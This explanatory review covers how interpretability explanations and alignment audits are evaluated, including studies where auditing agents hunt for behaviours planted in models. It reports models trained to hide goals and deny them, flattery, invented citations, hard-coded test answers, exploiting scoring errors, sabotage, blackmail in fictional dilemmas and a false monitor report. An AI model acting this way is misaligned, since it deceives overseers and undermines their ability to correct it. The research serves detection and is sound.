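*Open source automated interpretability* notes that random counterexamples are a weak test of an explanation's precision. Texts that nearly fit the explanation are a better test, but the paper adds that a model asked to write them may overlook some kinds. If the explanation is "stop", for example, the model may write "don't stop" but not "won't stop".

*SAEExplainer* (2026) used near misses to test explanations on people. Three annotators read an explanation of a feature and two texts with similar meanings, then chose the text they thought activated the feature. Guessing would give 25 correct answers out of 50 features. The annotators averaged 43.67 with explanations from the best method and 31.67 with those from *activation oracles*, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

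Tests that use only the strongest texts have the opposite problem, because they give high scores to explanations that are too broad. The explanation "English text" would fit every strong example of most features. In *Beyond Top Activations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues argue that crowdsourced studies are unreliable partly because they usually show people only the strongest texts.

The measure used to score an explanation also matters. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tested whether 18 measures respond properly when a concept's labels are incomplete or include extra cases. Only five passed, including correlation and the F1 score. Scoring on a mix of the most strongly activating texts and random ones failed, as did AUC. If a feature activates on 1% of texts and its explanation fits those and another 1%, half of the texts that fit the explanation don't activate the feature. The AUC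 is still .995 because the explanation correctly excludes almost all the inactive texts.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines several of these precautions. One language model writes each explanation from examples of strong and weak activations, and a different model tests it on passages from separate articles. The test passages cover the feature's whole range of activations. They also include random passages that don't activate the feature, and harder ones that don't activate it but do activate a similar feature.

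### Networks with random weights

An explanation can pass such tests and still reveal nothing that the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B wrote and tested explanations for 100 features from each autoencoder.

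In many settings, the explanations scored about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The gap narrowed as model size increased. As a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's usual representation in the trained model with random noise, and scores fell to near chance. The test can therefore detect nonsense, but it often can't distinguish learned features from unlearned ones.

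The explanations for random networks aren't necessarily false. Even a random network responds similarly to a token each time it appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a single word. Heap and colleagues found that features in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while features in trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The random network is a baseline, like shuffled labels in a test of written hypotheses. It shows what score to expect from a network that has learned nothing.

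### A new draw of texts

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about the scores of individual features. The study scored about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. In the table, a reliability of 1 means that features keep their scores when that part changes, and 0 means that the differences between features don't persist at all. The first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.

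| What the scoring model does | New draw of example texts | Different explaining model | Reworded explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts activation on each token | −.02 / −.05 | .57 / .44 | .86 / .93 |
| Picks out texts that activate the feature | .18 / .07 | .75 / .85 | .82 / .93 |
| Judges whether marked tokens are the right ones | .35 / .16 | .30 / .13 | .24 / .27 |

Rewording an explanation made little difference to the first two scores, but drawing new example texts changed them almost completely. On Pythia, the draw accounted for 59% of the variation in the first score, and the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

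Average scores were much steadier, so they can still help compare large groups of features. But choosing the highest-scoring explanations among thousands will partly select ones that scored well by chance. This may help explain why the explanations that Huang and colleagues tested did so much worse on new sentences. Among those explanations, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test. However, all of them had originally scored at least 0.8, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation.

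### Details from the explainer's own knowledge

Newer methods skip the example texts and train a language model to describe an activation directly. Such a model can fill gaps from its prior knowledge. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that these models may need training on the same data as the model they describe, which suggests that their descriptions sometimes come from their own prior knowledge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that existing tests for such methods can be solved from the conversation alone. These methods therefore need a control that withholds the activations, just as written hypotheses need one that removes the labelled examples.

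*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic method with a partial check on its explanations. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, a second copy turns the text back into an activation, and training rewards a close match to the original. The explanations still contain false details that fit the subject. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation included the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, royal annals that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true, and general themes were more reliable than specific names.

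### Audits of planted behaviours

An *alignment audit* investigates whether a model has hidden or unintended behaviours. To test an auditor, researchers train a model to have a particular behaviour and see whether the auditor finds it. Because they chose the behaviour, they know which hypothesis is right, which they don't with real models.

Anthropic tested auditing agents this way in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). One agent investigated a model with a hidden goal, using conversations, training data and tools for inspecting activations, and found the goal in 13% of runs. The rate rose to 42% when many agents worked in parallel and another process combined their findings. Anthropic had also used this test while developing the agent, so the rates may be lower on other models.

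A second agent had the easier job of building a test for a behaviour that researchers had named. Its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. The two agents' tasks and target models differ, but the gap in their results fits findings on other problems, where language models were much better at using a hypothesis than at coming up with one.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026) is a much larger test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours and not to admit to it. The behaviours include flattery, invented citations and a hidden preference for Russia's interests. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each run ended with ten guesses at the model's behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right.

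| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Plus summaries of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Plus a version of the target steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Plus many text completions from varied openings | 58.0% |

The success rate also depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the models. Averaged over the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

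Nine of the ten guesses can be wrong without penalty, so these rates measure how often an agent finds the real fault but don't account for false findings. An agent could also get some answers right from prior knowledge alone, since flattery and self-promotion are obvious faults to guess. The fair baseline is an agent that writes ten guesses without interacting with the model.

The planted answer isn't always reliable either. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models with criteria fixed in advance. A model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did. Only seven passed. The use of Qwen3-14B as the control suggests that the 13 were the benchmark's smaller models. The success rates in the table come instead from versions of Llama 3.3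 70B, all of which showed their planted behaviour more than the original model did in Sheshadri and colleagues' checks.

### Familiar suspects

Auditing agents often settle on an explanation too early. Anthropic's 2025 agent tended to fixate on its first hypotheses, which is one reason running several agents helped. If each run had a 13% chance of success, at least one of four independent runs would succeed 43% of the time, even if no single agent got better at revising its hypotheses.

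In AuditBench, the summaries of test conversations changed what the agents looked for. The conversations came from Petri, an automated tool whose standard instructions focus largely on high-stakes sabotage. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as other agents. In half of those runs, they used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, which agents without the summaries almost never raised. Agents with the summaries found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents without them, but found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37, compared with 60.

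Agents also fitted new evidence into familiar categories. One model was trained to grow more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Another model wrote programs that merely returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour.

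Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the clearest case of prior knowledge misdirecting a search. Agents investigated a model that had learned about errors in the system that scores answers during training, and had learned to exploit them. The documents describing these errors were in the model's pretraining data. Agents that could search only the pretraining data did better than agents that could also search the later training data. The agents with access to both apparently expected misbehaviour to come from later training and looked mainly there.

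Agents with no training data to search did better when they had the text descriptions of activations. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, reports that these agents succeeded 12% to 15% of the time, four to five times as often as the baselines. The descriptions mostly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause and didn't significantly increase the number of habits they found.

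### False findings on harmless models

Measuring false findings requires models without a planted fault. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test at Anthropic that included two such models and three trained to sabotage the company's work without hiding it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts and a report, and a human researcher had two hours to judge all five models.

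The researcher identified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two harmless models. Guessing by coin toss would get all five right one time in 32. The harmless models still showed some suspicious behavior, and one of them made a false report when it acted as a monitor.

The agent's report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage when summarising individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of them, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do, which made the averages harder to tell apart. The human succeeded by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

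### Training on cases like the test

When developers correct a fault in a model, they face a related question of whether success on a narrow set of cases carries over to others. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined this question in *Teaching Claude Why*, studying Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmail, in fictional dilemmas. Their work concerns training a model rather than writing hypotheses.

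The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant behaved well in dilemmas similar to those in the test. Misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%, and to about 3% when the example responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well. But training on such dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, so the test had become less useful for detecting the misbehaviour that remained.

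In another set of examples, the assistant advised users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. These examples differed much more from the test, yet they improved test results by the same amount with a twenty-eighth of the training text. The resulting model also did better on an older version of the separate audit. The quality of the responses mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate of misbehaviour on the test was 19%.

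### What the errors cost

A false explanation is most dangerous when it is reassuring. Suppose a feature is labeled "crime fiction" because the texts that activate it most strongly all come from novels, but it also activates weakly when a model plans to break the law. A team that sees the feature activate during a coding task may dismiss it as a quirk. If the label had been falsely alarming, the team would probably have investigated and found the mistake. But false alarms also take time away from real problems. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and agents that could use this steering did worse than agents that couldn't.

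An audit that finds nothing can also be falsely reassuring. Suppose one model in five has a hidden fault, and an audit finds it 35% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability of a fault falls only from 20% to 14%. If the audit found 90% of faults, the probability would fall to about 2%.

A strong prior speeds up the search for familiar faults, but it can lead auditors to overlook a new kind of failure or mistake it for a known one. Tests with planted faults can't fully measure this risk, since researchers can plant only faults they have thought of. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training may make planted faults easier to find than naturally occurring ones. Auditors can reduce the risk by starting separate agents from different hypotheses and having some of them examine the transcripts before seeing any list of common faults.
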